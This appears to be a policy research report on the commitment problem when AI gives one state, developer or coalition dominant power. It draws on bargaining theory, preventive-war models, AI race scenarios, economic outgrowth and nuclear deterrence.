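# Can a dominant AI power be held to its promises? Power concentration and the commitment problem

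## The question, the parties and the terms

A commitment problem arises when two parties would both gain from an agreement, but one of them will later do better by breaking it and cannot bind itself in advance. Economists and strategists have studied the problem since at least the 1950s, in settings such as wage talks, tariff negotiations and military threats. It matters for powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks, because they might give one state, company or coalition far more power than anyone else. An actor in that position could still make promises, but it is unclear whether anyone could rely on them.

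Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China agree to share the resources that advanced AI will bring, before either knows which of them will lead. Suppose the split is even, and a few years later the United States is far ahead. Its AI systems do most of its research, and China has no weapon or sanction that could hurt it much. When the first large transfer to China falls due, why would the United States still make it?

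No court or stronger power can force the leading state to keep its promise. States often keep treaties because a breach would damage their reputation or bring sanctions, but Forethought points out that these threats stop mattering to a state that can gain lasting dominance by breaking its word. The example applies equally if China is in the lead.

The commitment problem can also prevent deals from being signed. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the US government might share gains from AI with other countries, Justen argues that governments may turn down deals they would otherwise want if they believe, even wrongly, that the leader could later defect with few consequences. The leader loses too, since it might gladly have paid a rival to halt a dangerous AI programme, but no offer will now persuade the rival to do so.

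In this report, the strong party is the actor that is dominant or about to become dominant, and the weak party is the actor that has to rely on the strong party's promise. The labels are relative. China in this example would be weak only compared with the United States, and would remain one of the most powerful states in history.

### Promises and what makes them credible

A commitment is a pledge to act, or not to act, in a certain way later. A credible commitment is one that others believe, usually because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes, or because breaking it will be impossible. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) illustrates the difference with a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and announces that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has little reason to believe him. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party,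 under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so his announcement has become true.

The buyer's bet backs up a refusal, but a deal to share the gains from AI needs a promise, which works differently from a threat. *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes (Slantchev 2014), defines a threat as a pledge to harm the other side if it acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to benefit it if it complies. A threat burdens its maker only if it fails and has to be carried out, while a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds. By then the other side has done its part, and the promiser has to hand over the benefit with nothing further to gain from that exchange. Most threats also include a promise, called an assurance, that the other side will be left alone if it complies.

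Defection means breaking an agreement because one gains by breaking it. A state that misses a payment after an earthquake has failed to perform, but it has not defected. Schelling held that parties need a promise "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat", and he pointed to a legal privilege of corporations, the right to be sued. A company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because lenders and partners would have no legal way to enforce its promises. A dominant state or developer may come to resemble that company. Its immunity from punishment is an advantage, but it also takes away its means of making a credible promise.

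Where there are no courts, an agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of its own interest, without an outside enforcer. Telser's test in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980) is that a party stops performing if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing.

The inability to commit differs from ordinary mistrust, in which one side lacks information about the other. Schelling illustrates the difference with a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to release his prisoner, who would gladly swear never to inform on him. The kidnapper may even know that the prisoner is sincere now. But both men can see that once free, the prisoner will have every reason to go to the police, so more information would not help them. Schelling suggests that it might help if the prisoner confessed to something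 he could be blackmailed over, or committed such an act in front of his captor, because informing would then hurt him as well.

Missing information is a separate obstacle with its own remedies. A politician who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot see how the voter voted, and Schelling noted that he may have to pay according to the election result instead. Between states, the remedy is verification, or ways to check that the other party is keeping an agreement. China could use verification to learn that the United States had stopped paying, but this would not by itself give the United States a reason to continue.

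### Power, its concentration and its abuse

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Power is concentrated when one person, group or state decides most outcomes and others cannot check it. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the most extreme case as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. It treats a power grab over a single government as a possible step towards this. No institution today decides everything, so whoever seized one would still leave many decisions to others.

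Definitions of power concentration differ on whether they include abuse. Stead and Hobbs include it. They count a case as extreme only if an actor acquires power through AI, uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and entrenches the result so that nobody can reverse it. That makes sense for ranking dangers, but for judging promises it seems better to separate having power from using it, because a strong party's promise is a pledge not to use a capacity it has. A dominant state that paid its rivals their full share every year would not have abused its power, but that power would still be concentrated, and the rivals would still depend on its decision to pay next year.

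80,000 Hours explains why that dependence is uncomfortable even when the people in charge mean well. Secure rulers have no incentive to keep serving others' interests. When those interests become inconvenient, the rulers are strongly tempted to backtrack, and they face no repercussions if they do.

### Four relationships

In the opening case, a leading state promises its rivals that it will share gains or leave them alone, and for now the rivals can respond to a breach with sanctions or force. The case is hardest when a rival has to give something up first. Justen imagines the United States asking China to stop developing the most advanced AI. China might worry that the United States would then keep the technology to itself and give China little in return for a major concession.

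A leading developer has a similar relationship with its government and the public. It may promise to test its systems, follow regulation or share the gains, and law, taxation and competitors now give others some leverage over it. Stead and Hobbs suggest that a developer controlling the computing power and AI models on which governments and industries depend could dictate terms and resist governance. 80,000 Hours illustrates how this could happen with a fictional scenario. The US government sets up a council of officials and laboratory executives to oversee AI development, and a company called Apex secures three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president later proposes to block an Apex merger, economic models generated by the council predict collapse, and the proposal fails. A government could also become the strong party by taking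 control of the leading systems, and its citizens would then have to rely on its promises.

The strong party may also be a coalition that makes promises to outsiders or to its own weaker members. Justen discusses "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe for a group of states, probably led by the United States. Members would adopt safety regulation at home, agree not to spread dangerous capabilities, and share benefits to compensate one another for the burden. A small member would take on the burden at once but receive the benefits over years. If the benefit is remote access to an AI model, the provider can cut it off at any time. States outside the coalition depend on a different promise, that its members will not use their combined lead against outsiders.

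The same relation holds inside a state between a ruler and their supporters. Heads of state have historically needed generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could mount a coup, and company leaders have needed boards and executives. These supporters can expect a leader to keep promises to them partly because they can withdraw their help. Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems could let a leader carry out decisions without such supporters. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks the wider question of who controls those who control the AI.

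### Why repeated dealings keep promises, and when they stop

Most promises between parties with no common judge hold because the parties expect to deal with each other again. For example, in a simple repeated game, two parties each earn 3 in every round in which both keep the agreement. A party that defects while the other cooperates earns 5 in that round. The other party then stops cooperating for good, and the defector earns 1 in every later round.

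Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party gives to a payoff one round away. At d = 0.5, a payoff in the next round counts half as much as the same payoff now, and one two rounds away counts a quarter. The two courses of action are then worth:

- keeping the agreement: 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)
- defecting now: 5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which rearranges to d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. In Telser's terms, the defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each later round, and when d is 0.5 the later losses together are worth 2 today. Parties who care about the future at least that much can keep their promises without liking or trusting each other.

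People can sometimes create this structure where it does not exist. In an example from Schelling, two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives second is tempted to keep the money, so neither wants to start. If they take turns giving small instalments instead, neither risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to pay the next.

Now suppose that defection also removes the other side's power to punish. The defector then earns 5 in every round. Defecting is worth 5/(1 − d) and keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − d), so defecting is better at every value of d. Patience helped sustain the ordinary agreement, but here it increases the temptation to defect. The advantage of defecting is 2/(1 − d), which is 4 when d is 0.5 and 20 when d is 0.9.

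The agreement fails well before the strong party becomes immune to punishment. Suppose that defection has some chance of disarming the other side for good, which leaves the defector with 5 a round, and otherwise brings the usual punishment of 1 a round. As the chance of success rises, so does the defector's average later payoff, and the strong party must value the future more for the promise to hold.

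| Chance that defection disarms the other side | Average later payoff per round | Weight on the future needed to keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 37.5% | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 3 | no weight below 1 is enough |
| 100% | 5 | no weight is enough |

With these payoffs, a party that cares only about its average payoff would break the agreement if it had an even chance of success, while a cautious party would want better odds.

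Repetition protects a promise only while the victim of a breach can still respond effectively, which it cannot do against a dominant power. In Forethought's account of how two great powers might sustain a sharing deal as they grow, each side must be able to observe the other's resources and capabilities, both must be patient enough to value future cooperation, and no single defection can be decisive. A state close to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely, fails the last condition however patient and observable it is. A rival that sees that advantage coming may refuse to sign, or may act before the other state gains it.

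The example's stark answer depends on three assumptions, and much of the debate about dominant AI powers is about whether they hold. One is that the strong party knows what it will gain by defecting and is sure it will get it. Real leaders may be unsure whether their advantage is large enough or will last. 80,000 Hours takes extreme concentration of power very seriously, but accepts that automated AI research might speed itself up only weakly, in which case no developer could keep a big lead.

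It also assumes that the strong party needs nothing else from the weak one. If the weak party still supplied labour, soldiers or some scarce component, it could withhold them, and the defector's later payoff might fall back below 3. Carvalho argues that capital and labour have depended on each other throughout history and that sufficiently capable AI and robots would end this mutual dependence, though he presents this as a tail risk, not a forecast.

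Finally, the payoffs leave out conscience. If guilt over breaking a promise lowered a leader's payoff by more than 2 a round, the leader would keep the agreement even if no one could punish a breach. 80,000 Hours considers it possible, though perhaps unlikely, that the people who end up in power would want to improve the world. But a promise meant to last for decades would also have to bind their successors.

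## Why a shift in power can defeat an agreement both sides want

A state that expects a rival to become dominant may use the power it still has to start a preventive war, an attack meant to stop the rival from growing stronger. This can happen even when both states would rather share the gains peacefully, because the rising state cannot credibly promise to keep sharing once it has pulled ahead. Until then, the rising state has to offer the other state enough to make waiting worthwhile.

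### Why war needs explaining

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should usually be a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two players who can divide $100 by agreement. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the war would cost them cA and cB as shares of the prize, both prefer any peaceful division that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

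His result assumes that the states do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argues that a better option than war exists even without these assumptions. Two states that both want an indivisible holy site could draw lots for it, with the same odds as in a war, and avoid the fighting. But they have no way to make the loser accept the result.

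Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach a deal in the bargaining range. One is private information, together with a motive to misrepresent it. If each player in his example were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own reformed army, but it could not easily correct the Russian view, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

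The other reason is that the two sides may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to, and repeated dealings don't help because a dead victim can't retaliate.

### Why the declining side fights

An expected shift in power creates the same difficulty, as a simple example shows. Two states share a pie worth 100 in each of five periods, or 500 in all. If they fight at the start, each has an even chance of taking all 500, and each loses 10 from the fighting whoever wins, so war is worth 240 to each. An even split in every period is worth 250 to each, so both prefer it to war.

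Suppose one of the states is rising, and from the second period on would have a 95% chance of winning a war. The remaining four periods are worth 400. The declining state could expect to win 5% of that, or 20, but would lose 10 by fighting, so the rising state has to leave it only 10 to keep the peace. In the first period, the rising state can offer it at most the full 100. The declining state therefore fights now, because fighting is worth 240 to it and waiting is worth at most 110.

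The rising state also loses by this. It would rather have paid its rival 245 over the five periods and kept 255 than fought, because war gives it only 240. It could offer this sincerely, and its rival could know that. But after paying 100 in the first period it would still owe 145, and by then it could prevent a war by paying only 10.

A much smaller shift is enough to defeat the agreement. If q is the rising state's later chance of winning, waiting is worth 100 + 400(1 − q) − 10 to the declining state. When q is 62.5%, this equals 240, the value of attacking at once. If q is higher, the declining state does better by attacking.

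The 62.5% break point depends on how the later bargaining divides what peace saves. Here the rising state sets the later terms and keeps all of those savings, as in Fearon's model of preventive war. If it instead took only what it could win by force, a rising state with a 95% chance of victory would take the 370 it could secure by fighting in the second period and leave its rival 30. The rival would still attack at the start, but the break point would rise to 67.5%. Between 62.5% and 67.5%, peace depends on how generous the rising state will later be, which again it cannot easily promise.

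Speed matters as well as size. Suppose that the rising state's chance of winning climbs from 50% to 95% in equal steps over the five periods. It can then pay its rival to stay at peace one period at a time:

| Period | Rising state's chance of winning | What the declining state could gain by fighting from then on | Payment needed in that period to keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 240 | 95 |
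| 2 | 61.25% | 145 | 72.5 |
| 3 | 72.5% | 72.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 83.75% | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 95% | nothing | 0 |

The declining state receives 240 in total, as much as it could expect from war, and the rising state keeps 260. Each payment is due while the declining state can still threaten to fight for it. The rising state ends up just as strong as in the first version, but it never has to make a large promise that its rival will be too weak to enforce.

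### Powell's condition

Powell states the general rule for a model in which two sides divide a pie of size 1 in every period, indefinitely. B is the present value of all the pies, and δ is the weight on the next period's payoffs, like d in the repeated game. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are the amounts that each side could secure by force at time t. Force destroys part of the total, so B is larger than M₁(t) + M₂(t).

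Suppose that side 1 is rising. The most it can give side 2 today is the whole current pie. From the next period on it can always secure M₁(t+1) by force, so nobody will believe a promise to accept less. Its credible offer is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)], and side 2 fights if M₂(t) is larger than that. Because 1 + δB equals B, the condition for fighting becomes:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

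An agreement fails when the rising side's power grows from one period to the next by more than peace saves. The amount peace saves is the total on offer minus what the two sides together could secure by force.

The condition also applies to the five-period example, where B is the 500 on offer and there is no discounting. The amount the rising state can secure by force rises from 240 to 370. This shift of 130 exceeds the 20 that peace saves, so the agreement fails. In the gradual version, that amount falls from 240 to 235 because there is one fewer period to win, and the agreement survives.

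Whether the prospect of a terrible war keeps the peace depends partly on how the rising state will later divide what peace saves. Under Powell's condition for patient states, the declining side launches a preventive war if the rise in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of value that would survive a war, exceeds the share that war would destroy. Starting from even odds, the chance of winning can rise by at most 50 percentage points, so no shift is large enough to cause a war that would destroy a third or more of everything at stake. This limit assumes that the rising state will later leave its rival what peace saves. If the rising state keeps the savings, moderate losses from war hardly affect the decision to attack. Doubling the loss from war in the five-period example from 10 to 20 leaves the lower break point at 62.5%, because the declining state loses the extra 10 in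 the war if it fights now and the same 10 in later bargaining if it waits.

Powell shows that the condition also covers cases in which the bargaining itself shifts power. If whoever strikes first has a large advantage, a state that keeps talking gives the other side the chance to strike first. A concession can also shift power when the thing conceded is a source of strength. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because its leaders expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. A deal in which China stops its most advanced AI work in return for later payments would have the same weakness, because stopping would reduce China's ability to insist on being paid.

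A different danger arises when a state can deter its rival but cannot bear the cost. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower considered what it would take to deter a nuclear-armed Soviet Union indefinitely. Eisenhower seems to have thought deterrence would work, but he feared that its cost "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. A state that could keep up in AI only by spending more every year might face a similar choice.

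### Evidence from history and the laboratory

German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power. In Fearon's account, they had reason to worry even if Russia never attacked, because a stronger Russia could pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. A declining state often fears the peace it will later have to accept more than it fears invasion. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but once Russia was stronger Austria would have had to give way, and everyone could see that Russia would then be tempted to press its advantage. Fearon does not think this logic alone produced the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, but their fear of decline made them more willing to risk that it would not.

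Missing information explains some wars poorly. Powell points out that British leaders in the 1930s became more willing to fight as they grew surer of what Hitler wanted. If missing information had been the main obstacle to peace, learning more about his aims should have made a settlement easier to find. Powell also notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides usually understood each other's strength and resolve quite well. This supports the idea that something besides missing information keeps wars going, but it does not show that a shift in power was the cause in each case. These examples also do not show how often a large shift in power passes without a war.

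Experiments can test the mechanism more directly, though only with small stakes. *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) reports an experiment in which paid participants repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed. Tingley varied how likely the game was to continue. A higher chance of further rounds led to more wasteful outcomes, even though a longer future usually helps cooperation. The theory predicts this because the side about to lose strength has more future rounds to worry about. The result supports the warning that patience can work against an agreement when power is shifting, but it is weaker evidence about governments, whose leaders face elections, coups and the possibility of nuclear war.

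### When a state chooses to rise

In Fearon's and Powell's basic models of preventive war, power shifts by itself, for example through uneven economic growth. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro object that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a state can decide not to make. If its rival can see the investment and would attack to stop it, the threat alone should deter the state from investing.

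In the five-period example, a state can build a weapon that would raise its chance of winning a war to 95%. Building it openly would provoke an immediate war and leave the state with 240, compared with 250 if it does not build. The state therefore does not build, and there is no war. The rival's ability to attack protects the agreement as long as the rival can see the weapon being built and can still act.

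If the state might be able to build in secret, however, it is tempted to finish before its rival can respond, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro show that such attacks can hit states that are building nothing, and they interpret the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way. On their account, preventive war requires uncertainty as well as a commitment problem. This seems a serious qualification to the theory, at least where power comes from a distinct project that a government could choose not to pursue. The qualification is weaker where power comes from growth that a government wants for other reasons and would be reluctant to give up.

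### Would a race for AI bring on a preventive war?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an American race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, could provoke an attack. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded, above all because superintelligence might defeat their nuclear deterrents. The paper notes that advocates have given both countries grounds for alarm. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, had called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

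They see only three ways in which a state could race without a significant risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, it might keep the project secret, or the rivals might believe they could win the race themselves. Mutual optimism about winning a war usually makes war more likely, but when rivals are all optimistic about winning the race, they have less reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, both the decisive advantage and well-informed, rational governments. Their argument gives people who accept the case for racing a strong reason to expect danger, but it does not establish that war is likely. The likelihood of war depends on how quickly power would shift, whether rivals could see the shift happening, whether their leaders would believe it, and whether force could stop it.

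A slow shift would be much less dangerous. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI improved military power gradually, other states could develop their own systems and keep rough parity. The danger arises if AI systems help design better AI systems and progress becomes explosive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this possibility seriously but also report the objection that new ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. It is also unclear whether explosive progress would lead to dominance.

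Researchers disagree more sharply about what a rival could see. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would be too large to hide and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that existing measures of them are imprecise and often wrong. Their view seems closer to the present situation, in which private companies train the most advanced models and sell access to them for ordinary work. A rival can find a large data centre, but it may not learn from it what the models inside can do. This kind of uncertainty worries Debs and Monteiro because it could lead a state to attack a project that posed no threat.

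Leaders would also have to believe in the danger early enough to act. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it, which would make a preventive war less likely. They expect the risk to be much higher if a rival's leading systems were clearly undergoing explosive growth. That leaves a rather short period in which leaders would both see the danger and have reason to attack. Slow progress gives rivals time to catch up, and they may not recognise very fast progress until an attack can no longer help. But a false alarm could occur in that period as easily as a real one, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

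The strongest reasons for doubt concern the use of force. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme. States could bomb data centres, but the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with the other over an apparently harmless activity. They draw here on a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash on the risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman answer this kind of doubt by arguing that an attacker might expect to keep the war limited. It could use cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, and would need to destroy only enough to remove the other side's lead.

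A limited attack of this sort differs from the wars in Fearon's and Powell's models, in which the winner takes the whole prize for good. It would be less destructive, and so more tempting, but it would probably also achieve less, since a state that loses its data centres can rebuild them, perhaps in secret and with a new grievance. An attacker would therefore be risking nuclear war only to delay its rival. A deliberate attack seems unlikely while leaders remain unsure what AI will do, but the possibility is not remote enough to ignore. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also see a less direct route to war through Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute.

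Katzke and Futerman believe that states can avoid the danger by agreeing not to build superintelligence. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to a race and will race only if it expects the other to. If so, states mainly need a way to verify each other's restraint. Fearon similarly doubts that a small number of states would have much trouble cooperating if mistrust of this kind were their only problem. But the situation is a trust dilemma only if each state would still prefer restraint when it was certain that its rival had stopped. Katzke and Futerman think that it would, because racing risks war, loss of control of the AI, and a concentration of power at home. A government that was confident of avoiding all three might see a rival's restraint as its best opportunity to race. The commitment problem would then return, and inspections would help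 only if they detected the racing early enough for the rival to respond.

The two sides could also avoid war without solving their problem. If war in the five-period example reduced each state's payoff by 200 instead of 10, as a nuclear war might, fighting would be worth only 50 to the declining state. It would accept even a settlement worth slightly more than 50 rather than fight, so the rising state could take nearly all of the remaining 450.

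## When a lead in AI would become dominance

A lead in AI makes a state stronger, but rivals can still hold it to its promises if they can hurt it, withhold something it needs, or catch up. A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) would leave them unable to do any of these. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) counts an advantage as decisive only if it holds "across all levers of power" and lasts indefinitely, a standard it takes from a forthcoming work by Coates.

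Most leads fall well short of a DSA. A company with the best AI model has a market lead, which lasts until its customers find something better or cheaper. Military superiority is a bigger advantage, but a state that has it may still not get what it wants. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a security researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, points out that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and its conventional forces are far stronger. Russia can still respond to pressure on its core interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. A hegemon, the leading state in an international order, may write most of the rules, but other states can leave its alliances, trade elsewhere or refuse to cooperate. A state with a DSA could overcome all of this resistance.

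### Faster research

Most accounts of how a state could reach a DSA begin with AI systems that speed up AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the amount of cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount humans can do. When they wrote, developers were training leading models with about 4.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, and better methods were making that power about three times as productive. Improvements made after the main training added perhaps another threefold gain. Once AI does a large share of all research, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Some of their inputs are informal estimates, and they expect much slower progress in fields such as drug development, where experiments take time.

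If AI progress becomes ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. The lead can also widen even if the follower makes no mistakes. Suppose the leader's AI takes 12 months to double in capability, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before because better AI does more of the research. A rival follows the same path six months later, so at first it is half a doubling behind. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, after about four and a half years, the rival has completed only seven, and the leader's systems are about eight times as capable. If each doubling instead took 20% longer than the last, the six-month lead would matter less and less.

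No fixed level of AI capability turns a lead into dominance. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that China would probably not be at the mercy of the United States if Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI, even if the United States reached superintelligence a week earlier.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state might also become dominant peacefully, by growing much faster than everyone else. Suppose it produces 25% of world output, roughly the American share today, or one unit for every three made elsewhere. To reach 90% of world output, it must make nine units for every one made elsewhere, so the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's has to rise 27-fold. If the leader grows at a rate g and the rest of the world at 3%, this ratio is multiplied by (1 + g)/1.03 each year.

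| Leader's annual growth | Years to reach 50% of world output | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 41 | 123 |
| 15% | 10 | 30 |
| 30% | 5 | 14 |
| 100% (doubling yearly) | 2 | 5 |

The faster rates come mostly from people close to the AI industry. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* attributes a forecast of 10–15% to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 30% or more to the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and yearly doubling to the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. Economists have tended to expect far less. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes a 2023 estimate from Goldman Sachs that adds 1.5 percentage points a year, and one by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek that adds 2.8. In the top row of the table, the leader gets all 2.8 points and no one else gets any, and dominance still takes more than a century.

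The calculation simply assumes that the leader keeps growing faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) offers a reason why it might. If AI and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output, and so its growth rate rises as it gets bigger. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy that starts with output Y₀ has produced, by time t, a yearly output of:

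Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Here k is a constant, and the growth rate is proportional to the economy's size. If two separate economies with the same technology start with 60% and 40% of world output, the smaller will have grown less than threefold by the time the larger has grown 16-fold, and the larger will produce 90% of the total. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can hold only for a while, but a fairly short period is enough to turn a modest majority into near-total economic dominance.

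### Trade, imitation and resources

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow more like a single economy. In Forethought's example, a United States with 25% of world output could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another. The leader, or a bloc around it, would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks reaching that share is plausible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and an eightfold rise in American output relative to everyone else's would take the United States from 25% to roughly 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

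No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on firms in several countries, and if trade stopped, the United States would have to learn to replace the machines it gets from ASML in the Netherlands. Forethought replies that a sudden end to trade might cut output by two-thirds everywhere, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to win trade terms that keep it ahead. But the damage might be unequal. If a leader with 60% of world output were the only one to lose two-thirds of its output, its share would fall to a third, and the rest of the world could then outgrow it. A supplier of something essential therefore keeps its leverage until the leader finds a replacement.

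Forethought finds imitation the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as DeepSeek did when it built its R1 model with training techniques from American companies. In the growth calculation, if the leader grows 30% a year and the rest of the world matches that rate after two years, the leader's share stops rising at about 35%. If the leader's output doubles yearly instead, its share stops at about 56%, which might be enough for it to pull away under Forethought's model. Whether imitation prevents dominance therefore depends on how long followers take to catch up to the leader's growth rate and how fast the leader grows in the meantime.

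The leader's own companies would shorten the delay. Forethought imagines American AI systems instructing German workers in using existing German factories to build better robots. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so such deals would be very profitable and American firms would compete for them. The new machines would then be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid sales that made the country richer, and Chinese companies might take the business. A coalition might accept those losses to exclude authoritarian rivals, and Forethought sees existing export controls on AI chips as a start. A small group that had seized power at home might also accept them.

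One reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argues that secrets will be much easier to keep once AIs do the research, because no human researchers could leak them and no human spy could join the staff. This is a good reason to expect less copying of AI research, but it applies less well to robots and other products that a buyer can take apart.

Coalitions also have a commitment problem of their own. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, so anyone invited to join the first bloc should wonder whether they will be in the second. A shared ideology might hold the members together, or new technology might let them make binding commitments to each other.

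Physical resources also limit growth. To reach 90% of world output in 14 years, the leader's economy would have to grow to about 41 times its starting size, which would take far more energy, materials and construction. Forethought expects growth to stop eventually, which would let other countries catch up unless the leader had used its temporary advantage to claim resources in space. Those resources are vast, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But a state with 60% of world output might get only 60% of them, especially if other countries anticipated the leader's move into space. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the world with a determined and well-coordinated effort to block imitation, but it holds this view tentatively and sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

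### New weapons and the nuclear deterrent

Even 90% of world output would not amount to a DSA if rivals could still destroy the leader's cities. Fearon develops this point in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers published by RAND. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not persuaded it to give them up, despite being far richer and having a larger arsenal.

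AI might help a state design a "wonder weapon", which Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes as a capability that could overcome cyber defences, disable enemy command systems and generally overpower any opponent. Fearon accepts that less dramatic improvements, such as better targeting or drones, could let the first state to use them seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from a country that has them. But a new weapon helps much less against a nuclear power's vital interests unless it also prevents retaliation.

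Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways a state could prevent nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, disable the networks the rival's leaders use to order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fired. AI could help with each. For example, it might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors to find submarines, or discover weaknesses in military software.

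The physical obstacles to a disarming strike are large. Radar hardly works through seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine might gain very little. The American command network includes more than 150 different systems, and some states keep bunkers 700 metres underground. Cutting off a country's leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed.

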